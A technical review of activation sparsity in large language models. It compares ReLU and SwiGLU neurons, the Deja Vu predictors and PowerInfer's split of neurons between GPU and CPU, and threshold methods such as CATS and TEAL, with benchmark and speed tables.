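The ReLU figures would be higher if Luo and colleagues had counted every nonzero output. In their 0.8-billion-parameter ReLU model, their measure gave 61% fewer active neurons than counting all nonzero outputs did. If that ratio also holds at the model's limit of 7.2%, about 18% of its neurons had nonzero outputs, and its exact-zero sparsity was about 82%, well below the 97% of the ungated OPT models.

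ReLU did not noticeably reduce quality in these experiments. Averaged over the five sizes, the ReLU models scored 54.6% on commonsense questions and 42.2% on reading comprehension, against 54.9% and 41.6% for the SiLU models. Neither function was consistently better. However, all the models scored at chance on harder tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge, so the results can't show whether ReLU hurts performance on such tasks. The results are consistent with Shazeer's earlier finding that the choice between ReGLU and SwiGLU matters little.

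A model's shape also affects its sparsity. Luo and colleagues trained nine versions of the smallest ReLU model, from deep and narrow to shallow and wide. Deeper, narrower versions had fewer active neurons, but the deepest and narrowest ones were unstable in training and performed worse. Li and colleagues likewise found that deeper T5 models were sparser. In a 32-layer version, fewer than 1% of neurons were active in many middle layers.

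Li and colleagues concluded that larger models are sparser, but Luo and colleagues found that the limit barely changed between 0.1 and 1.2 billion parameters, and for ReLU rose slightly, from 6.1% to 7.8%. This may be because Li and colleagues made models deeper or gave each layer more neurons while keeping everything else fixed, whereas Luo and colleagues kept the proportions roughly constant. If so, a developer can't count on size alone to make a model sparser.

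### Predicting which neurons will be active

Without a predictor, a machine has to read every neuron's input weights to find out which neurons are active. In an ungated layer, these are half of the layer's weights.

In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) first measured how much of a model could be skipped on each input. They ran OPT models with 30, 66 and 175 billion parameters twice on each input. In the first run they recorded which neurons and attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) had large outputs, and in the second they used only those. Leaving out 95% of the neurons and 80% of the attention heads kept the models' predictions much the same.

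Those neurons were hard to find quickly enough. A neuron is active if its input weights point in a similar direction to the layer's input, so in principle an engine could find active neurons with existing vector search software. On OPT-175B, two such programs needed more than 4 and more than 10 milliseconds per layer, while computing the entire feed-forward layer on eight A100 GPUs took 0.2 milliseconds.

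Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small two-layer network for each feed-forward layer to predict its active neurons from its input. For training data, they ran the full model on 500 samples of web text and recorded each layer's input and active neurons. A predictor with r hidden units has r(d + N) weights, where d is the length of the layer's input and N is the number of neurons. The ungated layer has 2dN. In OPT-175B, d is 12,288 and N is 49,152, so a predictor with 1,000 hidden units, for example, would have 61 million weights, or 5% of the layer's 1.2 billion.

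Even a small predictor causes a delay if the layer has to wait for its output. To avoid this, the predictor takes a vector from slightly earlier in the model, such as the input to the preceding attention layer, and runs while the GPU computes that layer. This works because each transformer layer adds its output to its input, and the addition is usually small. From the second layer of OPT-175B onwards, the vectors in consecutive layers have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, which means they point in almost the same direction.

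The predictor needs information about the context. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell even at 50% sparsity when they chose neurons using only the current token's input embedding, which contains no information about other tokens.

The predictors were more than 99% accurate in the early layers and about 93% accurate in the last ones. Accuracy is a weak measure here because, if 95% of neurons are inactive, a predictor that always predicted "inactive" would be 95% accurate but useless. The effect on the model's output is more informative. With 85% of feed-forward neurons skipped, OPT-175B's perplexity barely changed, going from 10.82 to 10.80 on Wikipedia text and from 7.72 to 7.74 on web text.

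Liu and colleagues also used predictors for attention heads, which let them skip about 75% of the weights in total without a drop in average accuracy. The model generated text 1.8 to 2 times as fast as with NVIDIA's optimised FasterTransformer software, and 4.8 to 6 times as fast as with the widely used Hugging Face library. The first comparison better measures the speedup from sparsity, because the second also includes gains from more efficient code.

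Skipping feed-forward neurons alone could not have doubled the speed. Before any skipping, each token took about 40 milliseconds, including 19 for feed-forward layers, 13 for attention, and 6 for communication between the eight GPUs. Eliminating the feed-forward time entirely would have made the model only 1.9 times as fast.

The method worked best with ReLU models. Liu and colleagues skipped only 30% of the feed-forward neurons in BLOOM, which uses a different activation function, and they attribute the lower figure to that function.

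### How PowerInfer divides the work

Deja Vu runs on GPUs that can hold the entire model, because any neuron might be needed for the next token. When Song and colleagues adapted it to fetch weights from CPU memory, OPT-30B ran about as slowly on an RTX 4090 as with ordinary on-demand offloading. PowerInfer also uses predictors but avoids most of these transfers by permanently assigning each neuron to one processor.

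Before anyone uses the model, PowerInfer runs it on general text such as Wikipedia and the web collection C4, and counts how often each neuron is active. The method assumes that these frequencies also hold for the user's own text. To support this assumption, Song and colleagues report that the most active 20% of neurons overlapped by more than 90% between different tasks.

**Placement.** A solver then decides where each neuron goes. Let aₙ be 1 if neuron n goes to the GPU and 0 if it goes to the CPU, let fₙ be its activation frequency, and let Mₙ be the memory it takes up. The solver maximises the total activation frequency on the GPU,

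Σₙ aₙ fₙ

while keeping Σₙ aₙ Mₙ below the available GPU memory. A matching limit applies to the CPU's memory.

If memory were the only limit, the solver could simply choose the neurons with the highest frequency per byte. But whenever a layer has neurons on both processors, one has to wait for the other and combine the results, which takes a fixed time T_sync. Splitting a layer is worthwhile only if the GPU holds at least C neurons, where

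C × T_GPU + T_sync ≤ C × T_CPU

T_GPU and T_CPU are the times the GPU and CPU take to process one neuron. PowerInfer estimates each time by dividing the size of the neuron's weights by the processor's memory bandwidth. The solver must give the GPU either at least C neurons from a layer or none.

In OPT-30B, for example, d is 7,168, so a neuron has 14,336 weights and takes up about 29 kilobytes at 16 bits per weight. Reading it takes about 0.43 microseconds from the CPU's memory and 0.03 microseconds from the GPU's. If synchronising took 50 microseconds (a made-up figure), C would be about 125 of the layer's 28,672 neurons.

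Choosing which neurons to put on the GPU is an integer linear program, because each neuron is either on the GPU or not. Such problems can take impractically long to solve exactly. PowerInfer groups neurons from the same layer with similar activation frequencies into batches of 64 and places each batch as a unit. This reduces millions of decisions to tens of thousands, and the solver finishes in about 10 seconds.

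Predictors take up GPU memory that hot neurons could use. According to Song and colleagues, Deja Vu's design would need about 27 GB of predictors for OPT-175B, more than an RTX 4090 can hold. But when Song and colleagues shrank a predictor from 480 to 320 MB, its accuracy fell from 92% to 84%, and the model's score on a commonsense test fell from 72.8% to 68.0%.

The sparser a layer is, and the more its activity is concentrated in a few neurons, the easier it is to predict and the smaller its predictor can be. PowerInfer sets each predictor's starting size from the layer's sparsity, then adjusts the number of hidden units until the model's perplexity is within 0.1% of the original. In four models with 13 to 70 billion parameters, the predictors had 5% to 9% as many weights as the model, and running them took less than 10% of the total time on average. Training the predictors takes several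 hours and has to be done only once per model.

PowerInfer computes one neuron at a time. Its routines check whether the predictor has marked a neuron as active and, if so, multiply that neuron's weights directly. Standard sparse-matrix software is designed for zeros scattered throughout a matrix, and spends time recording where they are or converting the matrix to another format. PowerInfer avoids this work because whole rows or columns are either needed or not.

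PowerInfer's sparse routine helps most on the CPU. Song and colleagues tested a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and found that a standard sparse routine was slower than dense multiplication until 87% of the rows were zero. PowerInfer's routine was faster than dense multiplication with less than 10% of the rows zero. On the GPU, it only matched the best existing alternative.

For each token, the predictor marks the neurons that it estimates will be active. Suppose the GPU holds neurons 3, 5 and 7 of a layer, the CPU holds the rest, and the predictor marks 3, 4 and 5. The GPU computes neurons 3 and 5 and skips neuron 7, which is hot but unmarked. The CPU computes only neuron 4, then sends its result to the GPU, which adds it to its own.

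Splitting the work this way introduces no error beyond rounding, because a feed-forward layer's output is a sum over neurons, which can be added in any order. The only other error comes from neurons that the predictor wrongly leaves out. The transfer is also small. In OPT-30B, the CPU's result is a vector of 7,168 numbers, or about 29 kilobytes at 32 bits, which is no more than the size of a single neuron's weights.

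Computing on the CPU makes sense only for small batches of tokens. In Song and colleagues' tests, it was faster than sending the weights to the GPU when the batch size was below 32.

### One layer of OPT-30B

Each feed-forward layer of OPT-30B has 28,672 neurons. At 97% sparsity, about 860 of them are active for a typical token. In the layer that Song and colleagues profiled, 26% of neurons, or about 7,450, accounted for 80% of activations. If the GPU holds those 7,450 neurons, it computes about 690 of the active neurons and the CPU computes the other 170 or so.

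| | Neurons | Weights to read | Time to read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active neurons on the GPU | 690 | 20 MB | 0.02 ms |
| Active neurons on the CPU | 170 | 5 MB | 0.07 ms |
| All neurons on the CPU, if it skipped none | 21,220 | 608 MB | 9 ms |

Skipping inactive neurons therefore reduces the CPU's reading time by a factor of more than 100. If all 48 layers were like this one, the CPU would need about 3.5 milliseconds per token instead of 434. The CPU handles only a fifth of the active neurons but still takes longer than the GPU because its memory is about 15 times slower.

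The actual engine was much slower than this calculation suggests. In one test it generated 12 tokens a second, or one every 83 milliseconds. Attention is probably part of the reason. OPT-30B's attention weights take up about 20 GB, and the 17% of neurons that account for 80% of activations across the whole model take up almost 7 GB more. The total exceeds the RTX 4090's 24 GB even without the predictors, so the CPU must have done more than compute a few cold neurons.

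The model may also have been less than 97% sparse in practice. In describing their speed tests, Song and colleagues write that around 20% of neurons were active for each token. They don't explain the difference, but the predictors may select many extra neurons to avoid missing active ones. With 20% active and the same 80:20 split, the CPU would compute about 1,150 neurons per layer instead of 170, which would take about 24 milliseconds for the whole model.

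### Speed and accuracy

Song and colleagues tested PowerInfer on two PCs. One had an RTX 4090 and 192 GB of CPU memory, and the other had an older RTX 2080 Ti with 11 GB of GPU memory, plus 64 GB of CPU memory. They mainly compared it with llama.cpp, which computes every neuron. All results in this table are for one request at a time.

| Graphics card | Bits per weight | Average speedup over llama.cpp | Highest speedup |
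|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 16 | 7.23 | 11.69 |
| RTX 4090 | 4 | 2.89 | 4.28 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 16 | 4.71 | 7.06 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 4 | 5.01 | 8.00 |

On the RTX 4090, PowerInfer averaged 8.32 tokens a second at 16 bits and 13.20 at 4 bits. Its largest speedup over llama.cpp was 11.69 times, for a ReLU version of Falcon with 40 billion parameters. The advantage on this card was smaller at 4 bits, probably because more of each model fits on the GPU, so llama.cpp runs fewer layers on the slower CPU. For two SwiGLU models at 16 bits, the speedup was only 1.5 to 1.7 times.

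On an RTX 4090 at 16 bits, PowerInfer was on average 6.19 times as fast as SpecInfer. SpecInfer uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. It spent over 95% of its time moving weights, so it was poorly suited to models that don't fit on the GPU.

To find out where the speedup came from, Song and colleagues added PowerInfer's components to llama.cpp one by one.

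| Components added to llama.cpp | Falcon-40B, RTX 4090 | Bamboo-7B, RTX 2080 Ti |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors and neuron-level routines | 3.32 | 1.87 |
| The above, with each layer split at random between GPU and CPU | 7.80 | 2.60 |
| The above, with neurons placed by the solver | 11.69 | 3.62 |

Falcon ran 1.5 times as fast with hot neurons on the GPU as with neurons placed at random, and Bamboo, a smaller ReLU-based model, ran 1.4 times as fast. Most of the speedup over llama.cpp came from skipping inactive neurons and from letting the CPU and GPU work on the same layer. Skew therefore helps, but a sparse model with little skew could still get much of that speedup.

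The advantage shrinks when the engine processes many tokens together. With long prompts and answers of fewer than eight tokens, the speedup was between 1.07× and 4×, because different prompt tokens activate different neurons, so the CPU has to compute many of the cold ones. With Falcon-40B, the speedup averaged 6.08× for batch sizes below 32 and was 4.38× at 32. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) points out that speculative decoding has the same drawback.

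Skipping neurons cost little accuracy. The table shows average scores on five tests of commonsense, science, general knowledge and mathematics.

| Model | All neurons | PowerInfer |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-7B | 39.69% | 39.67% |
| OPT-13B | 40.21% | 40.48% |
| Falcon-40B (ReLU) | 56.23% | 55.95% |
| LLaMA2-13B (ReGLU) | 51.73% | 50.79% |
| LLaMA2-70B (ReGLU) | 66.99% | 66.57% |

The OPT results are weaker evidence than they look because both OPT models had little accuracy to lose. They scored about 25% on the general-knowledge test, no better than random guessing, and about 2% on the mathematics test. The other three models are more capable, and all of them lost a little accuracy, at most 2.4 percentage points on any one test. The figures for the 70-billion-parameter model may contain an error, because its general-knowledge and mathematics scores are identical.

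The losses are small partly because the neurons that the predictors miss tend to have little effect on the output. Song and colleagues compared OPT-7B's outputs with and without predictors and found that wrong predictions changed them by only about 0.4%, measured by cosine similarity.

A user who wants a faster model could choose a smaller one. Song and colleagues compared Bamboo-7B with Qwen1.5-4B, a SwiGLU model with about half as many parameters. Bamboo took 11.85 milliseconds per token with PowerInfer and 18.54 without it, against 10.83 for Qwen. Bamboo's average test score was 65.7%, against 52.2% for Qwen. The two models had different developers and training data, so the difference in scores can't be attributed entirely to sparsity, but sparsity did let the larger model run nearly as fast as the smaller one.

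## The case that SwiGLU models cannot be split the same way

PowerInfer speeds up SwiGLU models far less than ReLU models. One reason is that SwiGLU neurons almost never output zero, so skipping one always reduces accuracy slightly. Activity is also spread more evenly across the neurons, which leaves fewer hot ones to put on the GPU, and predictors are less accurate at identifying which neurons matter. The SiLU function causes most of these differences, but the gate also contributes.

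### SiLU's negative tail

As its input decreases from zero, SiLU falls to a minimum of about −0.28 at an input near −1.28, then climbs slowly back towards zero, according to *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The table also gives the function's slope, which determines how strongly training can change a neuron's gate weights.

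| Gate value | SiLU output | SiLU slope |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.269 | 0.072 |
| −1.28 | −0.278 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.238 | −0.091 |
| −4 | −0.072 | −0.053 |
| −6 | −0.015 | −0.012 |

ReLU's output and slope are both zero in every row. SiLU's output stays within 0.001 of zero only when the gate value is below about −9.

Dropping one neuron's small output does little harm, but a layer has thousands of neurons. Suppose an engine skips 10,000 of them, and each would have added a vector 0.1% as long as the layer's full output. The total error depends on how those vectors' directions are related.

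- If the directions are independent, the missing part is typically √10,000 × 0.1% = 10% as long as the full output.
- If all the vectors point the same way, it is 10,000 × 0.1% = 1,000%, or ten times as long as the full output.

Even slight alignment between vectors can make their sum much longer. The sum of n vectors of length s, with an average cosine similarity of c between pairs, has a length of about s√(n + n(n − 1)c). If c is 0.01 in this example, the missing part is as long as the full output.

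Zhang and colleagues found that dropping the weakest 70% of the 11,008 neurons in a LLaMA-2 7B layer removed a vector 20% as long as the layer's output. The roughly 7,700 dropped contributions could add up to that length if each were about 0.23% as long as the output and they pointed in independent directions, or if each were 88 times shorter than that and they all pointed the same way. Real layers are probably closer to the independent case, because up values can be positive or negative, so many contributions should cancel.

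The tail therefore limits how many neurons an engine can skip. LLaMA-2 7B's benchmark scores fell by about 1% at 70% sparsity and by more than 5% at 95%. OPT-30B would lose nothing at 95% if the engine skipped the right neurons, because 97% of its neurons output exactly zero.

### The gate value is not enough

In a SwiGLU neuron, a large up value can compensate for a weak or negative gate value. A neuron with a gate value of 1 and an up value of 1 has an output of 0.73. A neuron with a gate value of −1.28 produces an output of the same size if its up value is 2.6, positive or negative. The up value has to be about 10 at a gate value of −4, and about 49 at −6.

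When the gate value is positive, a SwiGLU neuron adds its column of output weights to the layer's output if the up value is positive, and subtracts it if the up value is negative. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) points out that a weakly negative gate value reverses this, and reports neurons whose behaviour clearly differs from what ReLU would produce.

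An engine has to compute both the gate and the up value to know a SwiGLU neuron's exact output. By then it has read two-thirds of the neuron's weights and can skip only the last third. Existing methods therefore use less information to select neurons. *Prox* describes one that uses only the gate and another, COUNTDOWN, that uses only the up value. In Gemma 3 models, which have a GELU gate, Szatkowski and colleagues found that dropping small gate values worked no better than dropping small up values or small layer inputs. They suspect that this may change above about 30 billion parameters.

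### Trained models use negative gate values

Unlike ReLU, SiLU has a nonzero slope almost everywhere, so training can keep adjusting a neuron whose gate value is negative, and the model can learn to use that neuron's output.

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested whether models rely on negative gate values in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*. They ranked the neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B by how far the distribution of their gate values departed from a bell curve. They then set the negative gate values of the highest-ranked neurons to zero, leaving the positive ones unchanged. Doing this to 2% of neurons doubled the perplexity of Llama and Mistral, and 5% doubled Qwen's. The same change to randomly chosen neurons did far less damage.

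Altering the neurons with the most ordinary distributions did much less damage. Kong and colleagues had to alter roughly the least unusual 20% of neurons in Qwen, 35% in Llama and 50% in Mistral to do as much damage as altering the most unusual 1%.

Altering the unusual neurons made the models much worse at preferring a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, but raised Llama's error rate on eight tests of reasoning and comprehension by only about 4 percentage points. Kong and colleagues also examined one neuron in Pythia 1.4B, a GELU model, that responded very differently to similar inputs, such as those for "for" and "the". In eight of the ten pairs it separated most strongly, both values were negative and differed only in size, so ReLU would have turned both into zero.

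These results show that an engine can't treat every negative gate value in a SwiGLU model as "off". They are weaker evidence against skipping neurons in general, because most of the damage came from a small group of neurons. Two per cent of a layer in Llama 3.1 8B is about 290 neurons, and an engine could compute those for every token.

### An attempted proof

In *First Activations Matter*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024) try to prove that SwiGLU must produce less sparsity than ReLU. They extend Li and colleagues' argument that, at the start of training, the average gradient pushes the activations of active ReLU neurons down. The conclusion agrees with the experiments, but their derivation doesn't prove it.

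Let a be a neuron's activation and v one of its random output weights. With cross-entropy loss, Ma and colleagues find that the average gradient is made up of terms of the form

E[C₁v / (C₂ + C₃e^(−av))]

where E is the average over random weights, and C₁, C₂ and C₃ are positive numbers that depend on the other neurons. This expression grows with a. They then argue that a SwiGLU neuron has a smaller activation than a ReLU neuron with the same input, so training pushes it down less.

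The comparison of activations does not hold in general. SiLU(g) is smaller than g when the gate value g is positive, but a SwiGLU neuron multiplies SiLU(g) by its up value. With a gate value of 3 and an up value of 4, the output is 11.4, while ReLU would give 3. The appendix's assumption that the weights contain no negative values doesn't rule out this case.

The derivation also leaves out the slope of the activation function, which is part of the gradient for a neuron's input. The slope is 1 for an active ReLU neuron, but for SiLU it varies from 0.5 at zero to about 1.1 near 2.4. With the squared-error loss that Li and colleagues also consider, the average push on an input p is proportional to the activation times the slope. This product is p for ReLU. For SiLU, it is 0.68 at p = 1 and 3.11 at p = 3, so the push is weaker than for ReLU when inputs are small but slightly stronger when they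 are large.

Finally, Ma and colleagues consider only positive activations, whereas the two functions differ most for negative inputs. Including the slope and the negative inputs gives a better explanation. The average gradient for a SiLU neuron's input is proportional to

SiLU(p) × SiLU′(p)

where SiLU′ is the slope. This is positive when p is above zero, so training lowers p. It is negative between −1.28 and zero, so training raises p. In both cases, the input moves towards zero, where SiLU's slope is 0.5 and the neuron still responds to training. A ReLU neuron also moves down towards zero, but once a random step takes it below, it stays off for that token until other tokens or changes in earlier layers bring it back.

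The gradient pushes a SiLU neuron's input further below zero only if the input is already below −1.28, and the output then approaches zero without reaching it. If the inputs initially follow a standard normal distribution, about 90% of them start above −1.28. Adding a gate multiplies the gradient by the square of the up value, which doesn't change the gradient's direction.

This argument, like Li and colleagues' original one, holds only at the start of training. It helps explain why SiLU models lack exact zeros, but not how many of their neurons an engine could skip.

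### Hot neurons in three large models

To compare skew, Song and colleagues ran three models on about a million tokens of Wikipedia text and calculated the share of neurons that accounted for 80% of activations.

| Model | Activation function | One layer | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | ReLU | 26% | 17% |
| LLaMA2-70B, converted | ReGLU | 43% | 26% |
| LLaMA2-70B, original | SwiGLU | 69% | 75% |

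If all neurons were equally active, 80% of them would account for 80% of activations. The SwiGLU model needs 75%, so its activity as a whole has almost no skew. A GPU holding the most active 26% of neurons would handle 80% of activations in the ReGLU model, but between 28% and 41% in the SwiGLU model. This range follows from the 75% figure alone, because the neurons are ranked from most to least active.

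The comparison with OPT-30B can't show what causes the difference, because OPT differs in size and training data and has no gates. The two LLaMA models are a better match, since they have the same architecture and the second-row model started from the original's weights. The converted model appears to be the one that Zhang and colleagues made by replacing SiLU with ReLU and training on about 5 billion more tokens. Its average score on six benchmarks was 63.5%, against 69.6% for the original, so some of the extra skew could have arisen because the model had not fully recovered from the conversion.

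Song and colleagues probably also counted activations differently for the two models. If they used the same two definitions as in their sparsity figures, the 69% and 75% depend on the cutoff chosen for the SwiGLU model. The comparison is good evidence that the original LLaMA2-70B has few hot neurons for PowerInfer to exploit, but weaker evidence that SiLU alone is responsible.

### A layer with half its neurons active

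Repeating the earlier calculation for OPT-30B with 50% of neurons active instead of 3% shows the effect on speed. The GPU again holds 7,450 of the layer's 28,672 neurons, or 26%. With the skew that Song and colleagues measured in one SwiGLU layer, those neurons would account for 30% to 52% of activations. The table assumes 40%.

| | 3% active | 50% active |
|---|---|---|
| Active neurons | 860 | 14,336 |
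| Computed on the GPU | 690 | 5,730 |
| Computed on the CPU | 170 | 8,600 |
| Weights the CPU reads | 5 MB | 247 MB |
| CPU reading time, one layer | 0.07 ms | 3.7 ms |
| CPU reading time, 48 layers | 3.5 ms | 176 ms |

If the CPU skipped no neurons, it would need 434 milliseconds for the 48 layers. Skipping the inactive ones therefore makes the CPU's share of the work about 2.5 times as fast, instead of more than 100 times. Within the range of 30% to 52%, the speedup varies only from 2.1 to 3.1 times.

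This assumes that a predictor finds the active neurons. Without a predictor, an engine running a gated layer of the same total size would have to read every gate row, and the speedup would fall to about 1.7x, even if the engine could pick the right neurons from the gate values.

Song and colleagues' measurements were in line with these modest figures.

| Model | Graphics card | llama.cpp (tokens per second) | PowerInfer (tokens per second) | Speedup |
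|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B (ReLU) | RTX 4090 | 1.1 | 12.0 | 10.9 |
| Yi-34B (SwiGLU) | RTX 4090 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| LLaMA2-13B (SwiGLU) | RTX 2080 Ti | 2.1 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

OPT-30B and Yi-34B are similar in size and ran at about the same speed in llama.cpp, but PowerInfer ran OPT seven times as fast as Yi. Song and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on SwiGLU models to their larger share of active neurons, which leaves the CPU with too much to compute. They report accuracy only for ReLU-family models, so the SwiGLU speedups may have come with some loss of quality.

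### Four matched models

The models compared so far differ in more than their activation functions. To remove most of the other differences, Zhang and colleagues trained four models from scratch, each with 1.3 billion parameters and 24 layers, on the same 100 billion tokens with the same settings. They gave the gated models 5,376 neurons per layer and the ungated ones 8,192 to keep the number of parameters equal.

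| | SwiGLU | ReGLU | ReLU | Squared ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Average accuracy on eight benchmarks | 50.53% | 50.36% | 48.85% | 50.48% |
| CETT at 95% sparsity | Highest | About 0.4 | About 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Predictor recall at equal sparsity | Lower | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Co-activation gap | About 0.1 | About 0.2 | About 0.2 | About 0.2 |

SwiGLU, ReGLU and squared ReLU models scored within 0.2 percentage points of one another on tests of quality, too close to separate with one training run each. Plain ReLU was about 1.7 points behind SwiGLU. Squared ReLU trailed the gated models in the middle of training but caught up by the end. At this scale, SwiGLU was less sparse than ReGLU and squared ReLU, with no visible gain in quality. Zhang and colleagues left out tests of mathematics and broad general knowledge because the models were too small.

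CETT measures how much of a layer's output is lost when its weakest neurons are dropped, relative to the full output. It was higher for the SwiGLU model than for the other three at every level of sparsity, so an engine can skip fewer neurons in the SwiGLU model for the same error. In all four models, benchmark scores changed little until CETT reached about 0.2, then fell. The squared-ReLU model reached a CETT of about 0.2 at 95% sparsity, and at close to 90% sparsity its scores had dropped by less than 0.1%.

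Making a SwiGLU model larger may not make it sparser. Zhang and colleagues compared LLaMA-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that, with SwiGLU, the relation between sparsity and error was similar at every size. In versions converted to ReGLU, the larger models were sparser.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for neurons that are often active together. For each pair of neurons i and j, they calculated the share of neuron i's active tokens on which j was also active. To get the co-activation gap, they took each neuron's highest share, averaged these over all neurons, and subtracted the average share over all pairs. A large gap helps an engine that reads weights from flash storage, because it can store neurons that are often active together side by side and fetch them in a single read. SwiGLU's gap was about half as large as those of the other activation functions.

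None of the four 1.3-billion-parameter models showed clear skew, meaning that no small group of neurons dominated. Zhang and colleagues did find hot neurons in some layers of every model they examined with about 7 billion parameters. In the lower layers of a 6-billion-parameter OPT model, for example, the top 20% of neurons accounted for more than 80% of activations. The researchers don't know why the smaller models lacked hot neurons, but suggest that 1.3 billion parameters may be too few. The experiment on the smaller models, which was their best-controlled, therefore supports the claim that SwiGLU reduces sparsity but can't confirm that it also reduces skew.

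### Why gated neurons are harder to predict

The predictors in the matched experiment had about 6% as many weights as the layers they served. Zhang and colleagues selected the 20% of neurons that the predictors scored highest, then measured recall, the share of truly active neurons included in that selection. Recall was higher for ReLU and squared ReLU than for SwiGLU and ReGLU.

The predictor's design may explain part of this. For an input x, it computes

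sigmoid(W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂)

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices and b₁ and b₂ are constants. There is no activation function between the two matrices, so for each neuron the predictor can only divide all possible inputs with a single flat boundary. That suits an ungated ReLU neuron, which becomes active when one dot product, uᵢ · x, is large enough. A gated neuron can have a large output when its up value is strongly positive or strongly negative, so its active inputs lie in two separate regions. SwiGLU adds two more, where the gate value is negative but the up value is large. A more complex predictor could represent these regions, but it would take more memory and time.

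*Efficient LLM Inference using Dynamic Input Pruning and Cache-Aware Masking* (2024) describes a similar test on a larger model. The test used the same predictor design and training data for Mistral-7B, a SwiGLU model, and TurboSparse-Mistral, a version retrained to use ReLU. With half the neurons skipped, accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by almost 10% for the original and barely at all for the ReLU version. The paper attributes this partly to SwiGLU models having fewer unimportant neurons, which makes a wrong prediction more likely to skip an important one.

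Predictors can fail badly on SwiGLU models. When Ma and colleagues used Deja Vu's predictors on LLaMA-2 7B, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 13.95% to 7.22%. They argue that without ReLU, a neuron's importance depends more on earlier tokens, which makes it harder to predict. This explanation is not convincing by itself, because attention layers mix information from earlier tokens into the input of every feed-forward layer in ReLU models too, and Liu and colleagues found that predicting active neurons in OPT, a ReLU model, required that context. LLaMA models perform poorly when many neurons are skipped, which Ma and colleagues' *Dynamic Activation Pitfalls in LLaMA Models* (2024) also attributes to the difficulty of prediction, along with the lack of sparsity.

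### How much of the problem is the gate

ReGLU keeps ReLU's exact zeros but shares some of SwiGLU's weaknesses. In the matched experiment, its neurons were harder to predict than those of the ungated models. For ReGLU models converted from LLaMA2, Song and colleagues list sparsity of 70% at 7 billion parameters, 78% at 13 billion and 82% at 70 billion. Falcon-40B, which has no gates, reached 95% after conversion to ReLU. Gates could explain the LLaMA2 models' lower sparsity, but these models also differed from Falcon-40B in their original training and in how developers converted them.

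Gates could reduce sparsity because a gated neuron has two ways to make its output small. Training can push the gate value below zero, which turns the neuron off, or shrink the up value, which leaves a small but nonzero output. An ungated ReLU neuron has no up value, so training can only turn it off or shrink its output weights.

Gated models can still be very sparse. In the matched experiment, ReGLU and ungated ReLU had similar errors at 95% sparsity. Luo and colleagues trained ReLU and SiLU models that all had gates, and the ReLU models were far sparser, so the activation function accounts for that difference. The gate mainly makes the active neurons harder to find.

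## The case that SwiGLU models are sparse enough without retraining

Some researchers argue that an inference engine can skip a SwiGLU neuron if it barely changes the layer's output for a given token, even when its activation is not exactly zero. They think most SwiGLU neurons have this little effect on any given token. If they are right, these models do not need retraining, and the remaining problem is to find the unimportant neurons quickly.

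### Dropping the weakest neurons

Zhang and colleagues compare weak SwiGLU neurons to resting neurons in the brain, which still send occasional signals but have little effect on the neurons that receive them. Their main evidence is that LLaMA-2 7B's benchmark scores fell by only about 1% at 70% sparsity, though they fell by more than 5% at 95% sparsity.

Newer models gave similar results. In an experiment in *Prox*, keeping only the 30% of neurons with the largest outputs raised perplexity by less than 3% in most of the models tested. The paper attributes this to the shape of the distribution. Neuron outputs roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and longer tails than a bell curve. If an engine drops the smallest fraction p of values from a Laplace distribution, the rest keep a share

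(1 − p)/2 × (a² + 2a + 2), where a = −ln(1 − p),

of the total squared size. For p = 0.7 that is 88%, compared with 78% for a bell curve.

Both experiments computed every neuron before choosing, so an engine would need a cheaper way to find the weak ones.

### Thresholding the gate

In *CATS*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) use the gate values to choose which neurons to drop. They run the model on 500 samples of text and record the sizes of the activated gate values in each layer. To drop 70% of neurons, they set the layer's cutoff at the size that 70% of those values fall below, which is about 0.15. When the model generates text, the engine computes every gate value, then reads the up and output weights only for neurons whose gate values are larger in size than the cutoff.

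The table shows average accuracy on eight tests of commonsense, science and reading comprehension, without any retraining.

| Neurons dropped | Mistral-7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 68.9% | 64.3% |
| 70% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| 90% | 43.7% | 47.6% |
| All with negative gate values (ReLU instead of SiLU) | 32.3% | 35.3% |

Replacing SiLU with ReLU did more damage than dropping the 90% of neurons with the smallest activation magnitudes. ReLU removes large negative values and keeps tiny positive ones, whereas CATS ignores the sign.

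CATS reduced the time per token by only about 15%. The engine still has to read all the gate weights, so dropping half the neurons avoids reading a third of the feed-forward weights, or roughly a quarter of all the model's weights.

### Thresholding every input

TEAL, introduced in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024), avoids computing the gate in full. It applies a cutoff to the input of every weight matrix, including those in the attention layers. If an input value is close to zero, the engine treats it as zero and skips the weights that would have multiplied it.

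TEAL's sparsity is therefore a share of weights rather than neurons. A dropped value corresponds to a skipped neuron only in the output matrix, whose inputs are the neurons' outputs.

Matrices differ in how much sparsity they tolerate, so TEAL sets the level for each one with a greedy search. Starting from no sparsity, it tries raising the sparsity of each of the seven matrices in a transformer block and keeps whichever change adds the least error to the block's output. It repeats this until it reaches the target. For Llama 3 8B, the search takes less than an hour on one A100.

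The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, with CATS at 25% for comparison.

| Weights skipped | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.07 | 3.12 | 5.87 | 2.93 | 4.92 |
| 25%, CATS | 5.52 | 3.42 | 6.78 | 3.64 | 5.87 |
| 25%, TEAL | 5.09 | 3.13 | 5.94 | 3.02 | 5.01 |
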